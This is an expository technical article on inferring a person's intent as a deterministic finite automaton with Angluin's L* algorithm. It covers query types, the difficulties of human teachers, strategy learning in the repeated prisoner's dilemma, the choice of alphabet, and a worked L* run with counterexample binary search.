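# Learning a person's intent as a finite automaton with Angluin's L* algorithm

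## What it means to learn an intent as an automaton

Learning a person's intent as an automaton means inferring what the person wants and representing it as a small, explicit machine. The machine reads a record of behaviour step by step, then accepts it if it fits the intent and rejects it otherwise. Suppose a household robot sees someone fetch a cup. The person may want tea, may be laying the table, or may have noticed that the cup is dirty, and each case calls for different help. With a correct machine for "wants tea", the robot could look up how close the person is to the goal (one step away, with the pouring still to come) and bring the teapot. The best-known method for building such machines by asking questions is L*, an algorithm that the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in 1987. Angluin was studying formal languages, and robotics researchers have since applied the framework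 to tasks that a person has in mind.

An automaton reads symbols, so someone must first decide which events to represent as symbols. The finite set of symbols is the alphabet, written Σ, and a word is any finite sequence of them, including the empty word ε. The tea example uses three symbols: *c* when the person takes out a cup, *p* when the person pours, and *r* when the person clears the cup away. The word *cp* means that the person takes out a cup and then pours.

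The machine itself is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes on L*, gives it five parts, (Σ, Q, q₀, δ, F). Σ is the alphabet and Q a finite set of states. The automaton starts in the state q₀. The transition function δ names exactly one next state for every pair of state and symbol, and F is the set of accepting states. To process a word, the automaton applies δ once per symbol, and it accepts if the state it ends in belongs to F. For the tea, with q₂ as the only accepting state:

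| State | on *c* | on *p* | on *r* | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: no cup out | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ | no |
| q₁: empty cup out | q₁ | q₂ | q₀ | no |
| q₂: tea in the cup | q₂ | q₂ | q₀ | yes |

On *cp*, the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁ to q₂ and accepts. On *pc*, it ends in q₁ and rejects, because pouring tea with no cup out makes no progress toward the goal. It also rejects *crp*, because the cup was gone before the tea was poured. The language of the automaton is the set of all words it accepts. Here, that is every word containing a *c* with a *p* somewhere after it and no *r* after it. This set is infinite, although the table has only nine transitions. A language is called regular if some DFA accepts it. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) models a human demonstrator with a DFA whose accepted words are the valid orders of subgoals.

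### A state is a summary of the past

The words *c*, *cc*, *pc* and *cprc* describe different mornings, but they all lead to q₁. Whatever the person does next, the verdict will be the same for all four, so the automaton doesn't need to record which one it read. The empty word and *c* lead to different states, because adding a single pour to each gives *p*, which the automaton rejects, and *cp*, which it accepts.

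John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this observation into a theorem in the late 1950s. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the language contains both uz and vz or neither. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) restates the theorem, a language is regular if and only if this relation divides all words into finitely many classes, and those classes are the states of the smallest automaton for the language. The tea example has three classes, and two continuations, adding nothing and adding *p*, are enough to tell them apart. Histories like ε are outside the language with either continuation, histories like *c* are in it only when *p* is added, and histories like *cp* are in it with either.

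The theorem is useful for learning an intent because it defines the automaton's unobservable states in terms of verdicts on whole words, which a person could in principle supply. L* collects these verdicts in a grid called the observation table and derives the states from it.

The theorem also shows that the method cannot learn some intents. Suppose the person wants to put away exactly as many cups as were taken out. The histories after two cups and after three cups are not equivalent, because putting two cups away completes the first but not the second. The same holds for any two different numbers of cups, so there are infinitely many classes and no finite automaton captures the intent. If the kitchen has only six cups, a finite automaton is enough, since it needs to track only how many of the six are out.

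### The learner, the teacher and their two kinds of question

In Angluin's setting, a learner builds the automaton by questioning a teacher who knows the target language. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the two kinds of question used here. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a word belongs to the language, for example whether *crp* counts as getting tea. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole hypothesis and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a word on which the hypothesis and target disagree. If the learner proposes the automaton that accepts every record containing a pour, the teacher could answer with *p*, a pour with no cup, or with *cpr*, in which the tea has gone again. Angluin leaves this choice open and requires a method to succeed whichever counterexample the teacher returns. *Formalized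 Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) describes this as a game in which one hidden automaton allows for many correct teachers, who differ only in the counterexamples they pick.

Membership queries alone can never identify the target language, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite list of answers, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. Equivalence queries alone would eventually identify it, since the learner could list all automata and propose them one by one, but this may take impractically long.

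Angluin showed in 1987 that membership and equivalence queries together make learning efficient. As she summarized the result a year later, if the smallest DFA for the unknown language has n states and the longest counterexample has length m, the algorithm identifies the language exactly in time polynomial in n and m. "Exactly" means that the learner halts with one final answer that is correct on every word, including words it never asked about.

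L* is a form of active learning, because the learner chooses which words to ask about. Passive learning uses a fixed set of examples, which suits a helper that has only recordings of someone at work, but the examples can leave the intent ambiguous. Recordings of *cp*, *ccp* and *cprcp* fit the tea automaton, but they also fit a one-state automaton that accepts everything. Examples of failure would rule out the one-state automaton, but they may be hard to get. *LATMOS* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assumes recordings of success only, on the grounds that staging failures in a place such as a hospital carries unacceptable risks. Even with both kinds of example, finding the smallest DFA that fits an arbitrary fixed set is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. An active learner avoids this difficulty by asking about words that one candidate automaton accepts and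 another rejects.

### When the teacher is a person

Angluin called a teacher who answers both kinds of query correctly a "minimally adequate teacher", though the requirement is demanding. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026), which applies this kind of learning to software, states the assumption as perfect knowledge of the system under study. For software, half of this requirement is easy to meet, because one can answer a membership query by running the program on the input and looking at the output, as often as one likes. When the target is a person's intent, the person has to imagine a scene and judge it for each membership query.

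The equivalence query is the harder of the two to answer. Angluin wrote that it may be too much to expect a domain expert to answer it correctly, and proposed testing the hypothesis on randomly drawn examples instead. Experimental evidence now supports her doubt. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether given sets of formal constraints would guarantee a win in a simple game of capture the flag. With three answers to choose from, participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the constraints, so they did well on those that guaranteed a win and badly on those that allowed a loss. For L*, wrongly approving is the worse error, because it ends the learning with the wrong automaton. The 45% figure does not carry over directly to L*, because the participants were reading temporal-logic constraints rather than automata, and checking them against the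 rules of a game rather than their own wishes. But the result makes it hard to assume that a person can look at a formal model and tell whether it is right. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, drop equivalence queries for non-expert users.

A person may sense that a hypothesis is wrong but be unable to give a counterexample, and the learner may then need far more queries. For example, if only one sequence of twenty two-way choices fulfils an intent, like a password, the smallest automaton for that intent has 22 states. Angluin proved that a learner who gets only yes or no answers to both kinds of query may need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 queries to learn it. If the person can give counterexamples, the learner can propose the automaton that accepts nothing, and the only possible counterexample is the password itself.

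Membership queries seem easier for a person to answer, and Angluin thought it reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases. But she noted that if the cases were X-rays of possible tumours, the learner would have to generate a convincing image for each question. The number of questions is also a problem. Roy and Huang describe one run for a delivery robot whose user wants every pickup followed by a delivery, with no second pickup in between. Although the rule involves only two events, the learner needed 16 labelled sequences with a plain-language hint and 20 without one. The labels came from a simulated teacher, which couldn't tire or lose track as a person might.

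People also get some answers wrong, and the original L* treats every answer as final. Suppose the person says yes to *cp* but, picturing the tea on the table, says no to *pcp*. The histories *c* and *pc* now appear to differ, so the learner adds a state that corresponds to nothing the person wants.

Learning from what people do, instead of asking them, also introduces errors. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot and took over when they judged that it was failing. By a reference measure of how good each action was, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The measure rates single movements, so it doesn't give an error rate for judgments of whole words, but a learner that treated every correction as a valid counterexample would often be misled. Having people write the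 rule down is also unreliable. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) compared the rules that people stated for arranging objects with rules inferred from their arrangements, and found that the inferred rules did better.

Some researchers therefore use a teacher other than the person. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) have a large language model answer the membership queries from a description of the task. The person no longer has to answer them, but the algorithm then learns from the model's interpretation of the description instead of directly from the person's intent.

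### Why an automaton at all

The usual alternatives to an automaton are a reward function, which scores each situation by how good it is for the person, and a neural network trained on examples of the behaviour. An automaton's first advantage over a reward function is memory. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) uses a grid world where an agent must reach a goal tile, but if it touches a certain other tile, it must touch a third before going to the goal. Whether it is right to arrive at the goal depends on what came before, so no score attached to the goal tile can express the rule. A designer can fix this by making the relevant history part of the situation, which amounts to adding the automaton's state by hand. A recurrent neural network also has memory, but stores it as a vector of unlabelled numbers.

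People can also read an automaton, within limits. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents state machines as diagrams or transition tables and warns that they grow complicated quickly. It is doubtful how much reading them helps a layperson. In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) built a state machine for a robot that learns the names of objects. They expected most untrained users to find the full machine incomprehensible, so they displayed only an icon for its current state. In one of their test videos, a person names a cup before showing it, and the robot, whose state machine requires the object first, abandons the attempt. An engineer can find the cause in the transition table, but researchers have seldom tested whether an untrained user can. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can interpret formal specifications,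 and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

The stronger reason to use an automaton is what a program can do with it. A program can run any record through the transitions and report whether the automaton accepts it. It can also compare two automata and find a word on which they differ, if there is one. Finally, it can combine automata. For example, it can add the two-state rule "never clear a cup away" to the three-state tea automaton by running both side by side and tracking the pair of states. The combined automaton has at most six states and accepts exactly the records that both accept.

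*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) tests this in the video game Minecraft by combining a learned automaton for mining diamonds with a learned one for "sleep at night". The resulting agent found a diamond and followed the rule in all five trials. Two agents that write ordinary program code, each run with and without added checks, never did both in the same trial. Each condition had only five trials, and the paper treats the comparison as descriptive. It also limits its guarantee to the two learned automata, so if the automaton for "sleep at night" misses part of what the user meant, the combination misses it too.

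Zhan and colleagues object that automata depend on handmade symbols, which fit poorly with camera images and continuous movement. They train a neural network to imitate an automaton directly from observations. A plain DFA also can only accept or reject, so it treats a hurried cup of tea and a perfect one alike. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* addresses this by adding probabilities to the transitions to show which acceptable ways of doing the task the demonstrator prefers.

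## Choosing what the automaton stands for and what its symbols are

Someone has to decide what it means for a word to belong to the language before the learner can make membership queries. The tea automaton models a task. It accepts the sequences of steps after which the person would call the task done, so a helper can use it to find a remaining step and do it.

An automaton can also model a signal. Suppose a person taps an empty cup on the table twice to mean "fill this for me". The automaton for this signal reads the person's movements and accepts once they amount to the request. It doesn't describe how to fill the cup, so a designer has to attach the response separately, for instance by giving the helper one automaton for each response a person might want. But the helper can act on a request before the person starts the task.

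A strategy is the way a person responds to what others do. Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, share the washing-up, and Ana washes up tonight only if Ben did so last night. An automaton for Ana's strategy reads Ben's actions and outputs Ana's responses. A helper that takes over Ben's share can use the automaton to predict how Ana will respond if the helper skips an evening. A model of the task "clean dishes" would not include how Ana responds.

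What the automaton stands for determines how the person answers a membership query. For a task, they judge whether a record counts as done, and for a signal, whether a movement carries the meaning. For a strategy, they have to predict what they would do. A learner can also find out what they do by watching them, as the earliest work on strategies did.

### Learning a strategy without a teacher

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent (cooperate, *C*) or confess (defect, *D*). *Limitations of Learning in Automata-Based Systems* (Oliveira, 2010) uses a version in which each gets two years if both stay silent and four if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five. Players repeat the game many times, so each can react to the other's past moves. The strategy "tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first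 round and then copies the other player's last move. As an automaton, it needs two states, and if the cooperating state is accepting, its language consists of the empty word and every word ending in *C*.

*Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) assumes that the other player is a finite automaton of this kind. The learner infers the automaton from its input and output behaviour, then finds the strategy with the highest payoff against it. The second step is fairly easy. Play against a finite automaton eventually repeats, and *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) points out that the learner need only compare cycles that pass through each state at most once. Tit-for-tat has three such cycles. The learner gets two years in prison per round by always cooperating, four by always defecting, and an average of two and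 a half by alternating, so it should cooperate.

The inference step uses an algorithm called US-L*, for "unsupervised L*". The learner has no one to answer membership queries and cannot rewind the game to see what the other player would have done after a different history. The algorithm keeps a table like Angluin's. It enters the observed move where play has supplied one, and otherwise enters its current model's prediction, which it revises later if necessary. The other player's next move takes the place of the equivalence query. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), the algorithm leaves the current automaton unchanged if it would have predicted that move. Otherwise the move is a counterexample, and the algorithm changes the automaton to fit, for example by adding states. Many automata fit any finite record of play, and the algorithm searches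 for the smallest.

The 1996 paper says its experiments show the algorithm's "potential merit". In a follow-up, *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) found that their learner did better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, which estimate each action's reward by trial and error. All of these agents were programs, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would fare against a person.

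Oliveira shows what the learner loses without a teacher. Take a partner who cooperates until the learner defects, and then defects until the learner has cooperated twice:

| State | Partner's move | after learner's *C* | after learner's *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | *C* | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ | *D* | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ | *D* | q₀ | q₂ |

The learner's initial model is that the partner always cooperates, so it defects, and the partner defects in return. L+, Oliveira's variant of L*, then gets correct answers to all its queries, which show that the partner would defect after one more move, whether that move is *C* or *D*. The learner settles on a two-state automaton that fits these answers, in which the partner defects forever after a single defection. A teacher would have supplied the counterexample, two cooperative moves in a row, but L+ has to generate that query itself. Oliveira notes that US-L*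 also fails whenever L+ fails in this way.

Acting on the mistake also keeps the learner from discovering it. The best reply to a partner who never forgives is to defect forever, at four years a round, and a learner that does so never makes the two moves that would expose the error. Those moves would add two years in total at first, then take two years off every later round. This is a reason to explore, and Carmel and Markovitch found in 1997 that exploration could significantly improve their learner's results. But exploration is also risky, because some partners really do never forgive, and a single experimental defection against them ends cooperation for good.

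L+ is guaranteed to find the right automaton if every state produces a different action. The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, so this guarantee covers automata with at most two states. Testing longer sequences of future moves removes this limit, but the number of sequences doubles with each extra move. Modelling several people at once also takes a lot of computing time. In Oliveira's simulations of competing firms, computing time grew polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of agents.

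Mor and colleagues proved that some strategies take exponential time to learn even when the other player never changes strategy. In their automaton of Q states, half form a cycle in which both players receive agreed average payoffs. The other half form a punishment chain, which the learner can leave only by playing one particular random string of *C*s and *D*s. At each new state of the cycle, an uninformed learner has an even chance of choosing the wrong move, so it enters the chain with probability 1 − (1/2)^(Q/2). For 20 states, that is over 99.9%. It must then search for the string, like the learner looking for a password, but no one reveals it.

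Mor and colleagues' positive result covers simple strategies, which for a given pair of payoffs are the automata with the fewest states and, among those, the fewest blocks of similar states. Each has one cycle and a uniform punishment chain, which the learner can leave by cooperating for a fixed number of rounds. There are fewer than 24Q³ of them, or 192,000 for 20 states, so a learner that knows the other player's strategy is in this class can enumerate them in polynomial time. A person who wants help has little reason to hide the way back to cooperation behind a random string, so the exponential case matters more for opponents than for partners. The assumption of a fixed strategy is harder to justify, because people change how they act as they get used to a helper. Mor and colleagues leave for future work the case where both sides learn.

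### Choosing the alphabet

The symbols can be raw movements, places the person visits, or events. If a sensor reports ten times a second whether a hand is moving left, right, up or down, a two-second gesture is a word of 20 symbols. There are 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) such words, and most of the differences between them are tremor and timing. This level of detail may suit gestures used as signals, where the movement itself carries the meaning, but a task rarely depends on it.

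Using visited regions as symbols gives much shorter words. A trip from the cupboard to the kettle to the table is three symbols, whichever route the person took, but the word doesn't record what the person did at the kettle. Events such as "takes out a cup" are closest to how people talk about tasks, but they require a detector. Albrecht and Stone give the example of robot soccer, where a player cannot observe a pass directly and has to infer it from changes in the ball's position and speed. If the detector reports a pour that never happened, the learner receives a word containing *p* and cannot detect the error. Some systems find their symbols by clustering sensor data, which saves the designer from defining them but produces symbols without names.

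Designers often merge consecutive repeats of a symbol, so that *cccp* becomes *cp*. This is nearly unavoidable when the symbols are regions, because otherwise a person who stays at the cupboard for five seconds produces a different word from one who stays for two. Merging shortens words and removes timing that has nothing to do with the intent. It is harmless exactly when reading a symbol twice in a row always leads to the same state as reading it once. The tea automaton meets this condition in all three states. The double-tap request for tea does not, because merging turns *tt* into *t*, the same word as putting the cup down. A designer could keep the merging and add a symbol for lifting the cup, so that the request becomes *tlt*, which has no consecutive repeats.

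No number of questions can make up for a distinction that the alphabet leaves out. Suppose that one person insists on pouring the milk before the tea and another on pouring the tea first. In the alphabet used so far, *p* stands for any pour. A finer alphabet would have *m* for milk and *t* for tea:

| What happens | Fine word | Coarse word | Fits "milk first"? | Fits "tea first"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
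| cup, milk, tea | *cmt* | *cpp* | yes | no |
| cup, tea, milk | *ctm* | *cpp* | no | yes |

With the fine alphabet, one membership query about *cmt* separates the two intents. With the coarse one, every proper cup of tea is *cpp* for both people. If each of them pictures their own way of making tea when asked about *cpp*, both say yes, and the learner ends up with the same automaton for both. The answers give no sign of a problem, but the helper will pour in the wrong order for at least one of them. If a person sometimes pictures the wrong order instead, the learner gets both a yes and a no for *cpp*. Neither answer is a mistake, but no automaton over this alphabet can match both, because it must either accept or reject each word. Adding states doesn't help, because both pouring orders produce the same word and therefore end in the same state.

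An alphabet that is too fine does less damage. Suppose it had separate symbols for blue cups and white cups, but the person didn't care about the colour. The smallest automaton would have just as many states as before, because from each state both symbols would lead to the same next state. The learner would have to ask more questions, but it could still reach the right answer. When in doubt, a designer should therefore keep a distinction, as long as the number of extra questions stays manageable.

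Albrecht and Stone describe a similar choice for models that predict a person's next action from recent history. Predictions can be very unreliable if the model leaves out something the person takes into account, but learning becomes slow if the model includes too much. A model that uses the last n observations, each with m possible values, may have to store mⁿ separate sets of probabilities.

### What a finite automaton cannot express

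Even with the right symbols, a DFA cannot count without limit, so it cannot represent the earlier example, the intent to put away exactly as many cups as were taken out. A machine with a counter can represent it. In *On the Inference of Strategies (revised)*, Swart and Richards study game strategies that use a counter, and others that need a Turing machine, the general model of a computer.

Representing degrees of preference takes an automaton with more than two possible outputs. A Moore machine is like a DFA, except that each state has an output from a finite set instead of "accept" or "reject". For the tea, the outputs could be 0 for no tea, 1 for a weak cup and 2 for one that has brewed properly, provided the alphabet has a symbol for waiting. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, learn Moore machines by asking which of two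 sequences ranks higher. A Moore machine can also represent a strategy with more than two possible moves, where each state's output is the move the player makes there.

A Mealy machine puts the outputs on the transitions, so the output can depend on the latest symbol as well as on the state. This suits a model of how a helper should respond. For example, a tap on the table could produce "pour" when the cup is empty and "do nothing" when it is full. Any finite Moore machine has an equivalent Mealy machine and vice versa, apart from the output a Moore machine gives before any input, so the choice depends mostly on convenience and size.

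Neither machine allows for chance. Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, inferred strategies from experiments in which people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used automata that move between states deterministically but choose their actions at random. One example is "85% tit-for-tat", which makes the tit-for-tat move with probability 0.85 in each round and the opposite move otherwise. Such a player has only about a 20% chance of playing ten rounds without deviating. An exact learner would treat every deviation as a counterexample and add states to explain it. With their random-action automata, Engle-Warnick and colleagues found evidence of two types of strategy. Participants rewarded and punished each other's behaviour, but too mildly, in theory, for the threat of punishment to sustain cooperation.

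*God does not play dice, but do we?* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2018) describes a long-standing disagreement about whether people randomise their choices. Theorists predict that they do, while analyses of experiments seem to find that they follow fixed rules. The distinction may matter less for a helper than for game theory, because a slip of the hand and a deliberate coin toss both break a deterministic model.

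Probabilities can also express uncertainty about what happened. Albrecht and Stone describe work that uses probabilistic automata to model other agents when the observer is uncertain about both the agents' actions and the state of the world.

### The same behaviour can serve different goals

An automaton can predict every move a person makes without capturing what the person wants. The flatmate who washes up only in turn may care about fairness, or may just want clean dishes for as little work as possible. Both motives produce the same replies to every sequence of washed and skipped evenings, so the strategy automaton is the same for both. If a helper offered to do all the washing-up from now on, the flatmate who wants clean dishes would be delighted, but the one who cares about fairness might not be. The automaton has no symbol for this offer, so the learner cannot distinguish the two motives,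 however many evenings it observes.

Albrecht and Stone make this point about all methods that reconstruct how a person chooses actions. These methods leave out preferences, so it is hard to predict what the person will do in a new situation. The alternative is to assume that the person is maximising some unknown measure of value and to infer that measure from their actions. This works better in new situations but depends on the person acting rationally. If someone always forgets the milk, an exact model of their behaviour includes the forgetting, and a helper that imitates it will leave out the milk too. A helper that assumes the person is rational may instead infer that they dislike milk.

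People may also act for the benefit of whoever is watching. Mor and colleagues mention a player who keeps choosing an option that earns them nothing for a while, in order to teach the other player to coordinate on a better outcome. A helper that read those moves as preferences would wrongly conclude that the player likes that option. It could make the same mistake with someone who exaggerates a gesture or repeats a step because they know the helper is learning.

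Human observers also face this ambiguity. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) gave participants records of play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had them build small models of the strategies used. Participants succeeded with several kinds of strategy, including ones that punish defection and ones that count. When more than one strategy fitted the record equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes defection. A designer who infers a person's intent from recordings could be relying on a similar default.

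Membership queries about a task avoid part of the problem, because the person says what they would accept, regardless of what they usually do. Someone who always forgets the milk can still say that tea without milk doesn't count. But the resulting automaton records which outcomes the person accepts, not why they accept them. If the kitchen has run out of tea, the tea automaton doesn't show whether the person would accept coffee instead.

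## Running L* step by step on a small example

This example is smaller than the tea automaton, so that every table fits on the page. The person wants to take out a cup and later put the kettle on. Before learning starts, the designer chooses the symbols *c* for taking out a cup and *k* for putting the kettle on, and decides that the automaton should accept exactly the words that fulfil the intent. The words *ck* and *kcck* fulfil it, but *kc* does not, because the person never puts the kettle on after taking out the cup. The learner starts out knowing only the two symbols. The teacher answers every question correctly and can always find a counterexample to a wrong hypothesis.

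### The procedure

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) gave the learner two growing sets of words, S and E. S contains prefixes, which are possible histories of the person's actions. E contains suffixes, which are continuations to try after each history. Both sets start with only the empty word ε.

The observation table has one column for each suffix in E. The upper part has one row for each prefix in S, and the lower part has one row for each word outside S that extends one of those prefixes by a single symbol. The cell in row s and column e contains 1 if the word se belongs to the language and 0 if it doesn't. The blog post *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* treats each row as a fingerprint. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, words with different rows must lead to different states. If two words have the same row, the learner assumes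 they lead to the same state until it finds evidence against this.

The algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. Fill every empty cell by asking a membership query.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. If the row for sa matches no upper row, add sa to S and go back to step 1.
3. Check that the table is consistent, meaning that when two prefixes in S have equal rows, adding the same symbol to both gives equal rows again. If s₁ and s₂ have equal rows but s₁a and s₂a differ in column e, add the suffix ae to E and go back to step 1.
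4. Build the hypothesis. Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state, and the row for ε is the initial state. From the row for s, the symbol a leads to the row for sa. A state accepts if its entry in column ε is 1.
5. Ask an equivalence query. If the answer is yes, stop. Otherwise, add the counterexample and all its prefixes to S and go back to step 1.

The two tests make step 4 possible. If the table were not closed, some transition would have no state to lead to. If it were not consistent, one state could have two transitions on the same symbol, depending on which of its histories the learner used.

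### Three tables and two hypotheses

The learner begins by asking about ε, *c* and *k*. None of them fulfils the intent.

| Row | Part | ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | 0 |
| *c* | lower | 0 |
| *k* | lower | 0 |

Both lower rows match the row for ε, so the table is closed. It is also consistent because S contains only one prefix. The learner proposes a hypothesis with a single state that rejects every string, and the teacher returns the counterexample *ck*.

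The learner adds *c* and *ck* to S, along with rows for their extensions:

| Row | Part | ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | 0 |
| *c* | upper | 0 |
| *ck* | upper | 1 |
| *k* | lower | 0 |
| *cc* | lower | 0 |
| *ckc* | lower | 1 |
| *ckk* | lower | 1 |

This table is closed, because both 0 and 1 appear in the upper part. But it is not consistent. The rows for ε and *c* are equal, yet adding a *k* to each gives *k*, with row 0, and *ck*, with row 1. Taking out a cup has changed what the kettle will achieve, and the column ε alone can't show this. The learner therefore adds the suffix *k* to E and fills the new column:

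| Row | Part | ε | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | upper | 0 | 1 |
| *ck* | upper | 1 | 1 |
| *k* | lower | 0 | 0 |
| *cc* | lower | 0 | 1 |
| *ckc* | lower | 1 | 1 |
| *ckk* | lower | 1 | 1 |

The upper part now has three distinct rows, 00, 01 and 11, and every lower row matches one of them. No two upper rows are equal, so the table can't be inconsistent. The new hypothesis has three states:

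| State | on *c* | on *k* | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00: no cup yet | 01 | 00 | no |
| 01: cup out, kettle to come | 01 | 11 | no |
| 11: cup, then kettle | 11 | 11 | yes |

The teacher says yes, and the learner stops. The learner has only the digits for each state, and the descriptions beside them are a human interpretation.

The final table has 14 cells, but *k*, *ck* and *ckk* each appear in two of them, so the run uses 11 distinct membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. An implementation could also skip the membership query for *ck*. The teacher gave *ck* as a counterexample to a hypothesis that rejected it, so *ck* must belong to the language.

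This run never fails the closedness test, but it would have if the person had only wanted the kettle on, with or without a cup. The first table would then have had the rows 0, 0 and 1 for ε, *c* and *k*. The row for *k* would have matched nothing in the upper part, so the learner would have added *k* to S as a second state. After two more queries, for *kc* and *kk*, its first hypothesis would have been correct.

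### Why the learner stops, and how many questions it asks

Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct automaton. Since different rows correspond to different states, the upper part can never have more than n distinct rows. It starts with one, and each repair in step 2 or step 3 adds at least one more, so L* makes at most n − 1 repairs.

The learner can propose only finitely many wrong hypotheses. To show this, *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton* (Reid and Cao, 2023) uses the fact that a hypothesis from a closed and consistent table agrees with every cell in it. Any other automaton that agrees with every cell either has more states or is the same machine with its states renamed. After a counterexample, the next hypothesis still agrees with all the old cells but also classifies the counterexample correctly, so it is a different machine and must have more states.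 The number of states rises with every wrong hypothesis and cannot exceed n, so there are at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses. In the run above, one counterexample took the learner from one state to three.

When the teacher says yes, the hypothesis is correct and so has at least n states. It can't have more than n, because it has only one state per distinct row. L* therefore ends with the smallest correct automaton.

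This argument holds only if the target is regular and the person's answers are correct. If the target is not regular, as with putting away exactly as many cups as were taken out, every hypothesis has a counterexample and the run never ends. A single wrong answer can also introduce an error into the hypothesis. If the person had said no to *ckck*, the row for *ckc* would have become 10, and the learner would have added a fourth state.

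The same reasoning limits the number of membership queries. E starts with one suffix and gains at most one per repair, so it has at most n. S starts with one prefix, gains at most n − 1 from repairs, and gains at most m from each counterexample, where m is the length of the longest one. That makes at most n + m(n − 1) prefixes. Each prefix has its own row and one row for each of the |Σ| symbols in the alphabet, so the table has at most

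(|Σ| + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n

cells. For the cup and kettle, n = 3, m = 2 and |Σ| = 2, which gives 63, far above the 11 distinct words that the learner asked about. No query is longer than m + 2n − 1 symbols.

Every part of this formula depends on how complicated the intent is, except the length of the counterexample, which depends on the teacher. For a three-state intent over two symbols, a counterexample of 64 symbols raises the bound from 63 to 1,179.

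### Finding the useful part of a long counterexample

Counterexamples taken from recordings are likely to be long. Suppose a sensor reports once a second whether the person is handling the cup or the kettle, and the first counterexample is a recording of 32 seconds with the cup followed by 32 with the kettle, which is the word *c*³²*k*³². The original L* adds all 64 non-empty prefixes to S. With ε, the upper part of the table has 65 rows, and the lower part has another 66. After the repair that adds the suffix *k*, the table contains 197 distinct words, compared with 11 for the counterexample *ck*, although the learned automaton is the same.

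Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to avoid this by finding the exact step at which the hypothesis goes wrong. Easwaran (2005), in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, describes their method using a sequence of mixed words. To build the mixed word for any cut in the counterexample, the learner runs the part before the cut through its hypothesis, then replaces that part with the prefix in S that represents the state it reached. It then asks a membership query about the resulting word.

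When the cut is at the beginning, this word is the counterexample itself, so the answer is correct. When the cut is at the end, the word is just the representative of the state where the hypothesis ends, so the answer matches the hypothesis's wrong verdict on the counterexample. Somewhere in between, moving the cut by one symbol must change the answer. The hypothesis made a wrong transition on that symbol, and the part of the counterexample after it is a suffix that proves the mistake. The learner adds only this suffix to E and adds none of the counterexample's prefixes to S.

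A binary search finds such a step without trying every cut. In the recording, the one-state hypothesis is always in the state represented by ε, so each mixed word is just the remainder of the recording:

| Cut after symbol | Word to ask about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | *k*³² | no |
| 16 | *c*¹⁶*k*³² | yes |
| 24 | *c*⁸*k*³² | yes |
| 28 | *c*⁴*k*³² | yes |
| 30 | *c*²*k*³² | yes |
| 31 | *ck*³² | yes |

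The answer changes between the cuts after symbols 31 and 32, so the new suffix is *k*³². The learner has used 6 queries, whereas the original algorithm would have added 64 prefixes. With the new suffix, the table is no longer closed, and repairing it adds *c* and then *ck* as new states. The whole run involves 18 distinct words, including the recording, instead of 197. For the two-symbol counterexample *ck*, the binary search finds the suffix *k* and ends with the same table and the same 11 words as the original algorithm.

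In this version, S has exactly one prefix per known state, so no two upper rows are equal and the consistency test is unnecessary. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) presents L* in this form and doesn't mention a consistency test. Hsiung and colleagues, whose learner asks for preferences, still use the original rule of adding a counterexample and all its prefixes.

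The effect on the worst case is large. Take an intent with ten states and five symbols, and a longest counterexample of 64 symbols:

| Version | Maximum number of queries | For this intent |
|---|---|---|
| Original L*, membership queries | (\|Σ\| + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n | 35,160 |
| With binary search, membership queries | (\|Σ\| + 1) · n² + n log₂ m | 660 |
| L#, all queries | (\|Σ\| + 1) · n(n + 1) + (n + 1)⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 | 727 |

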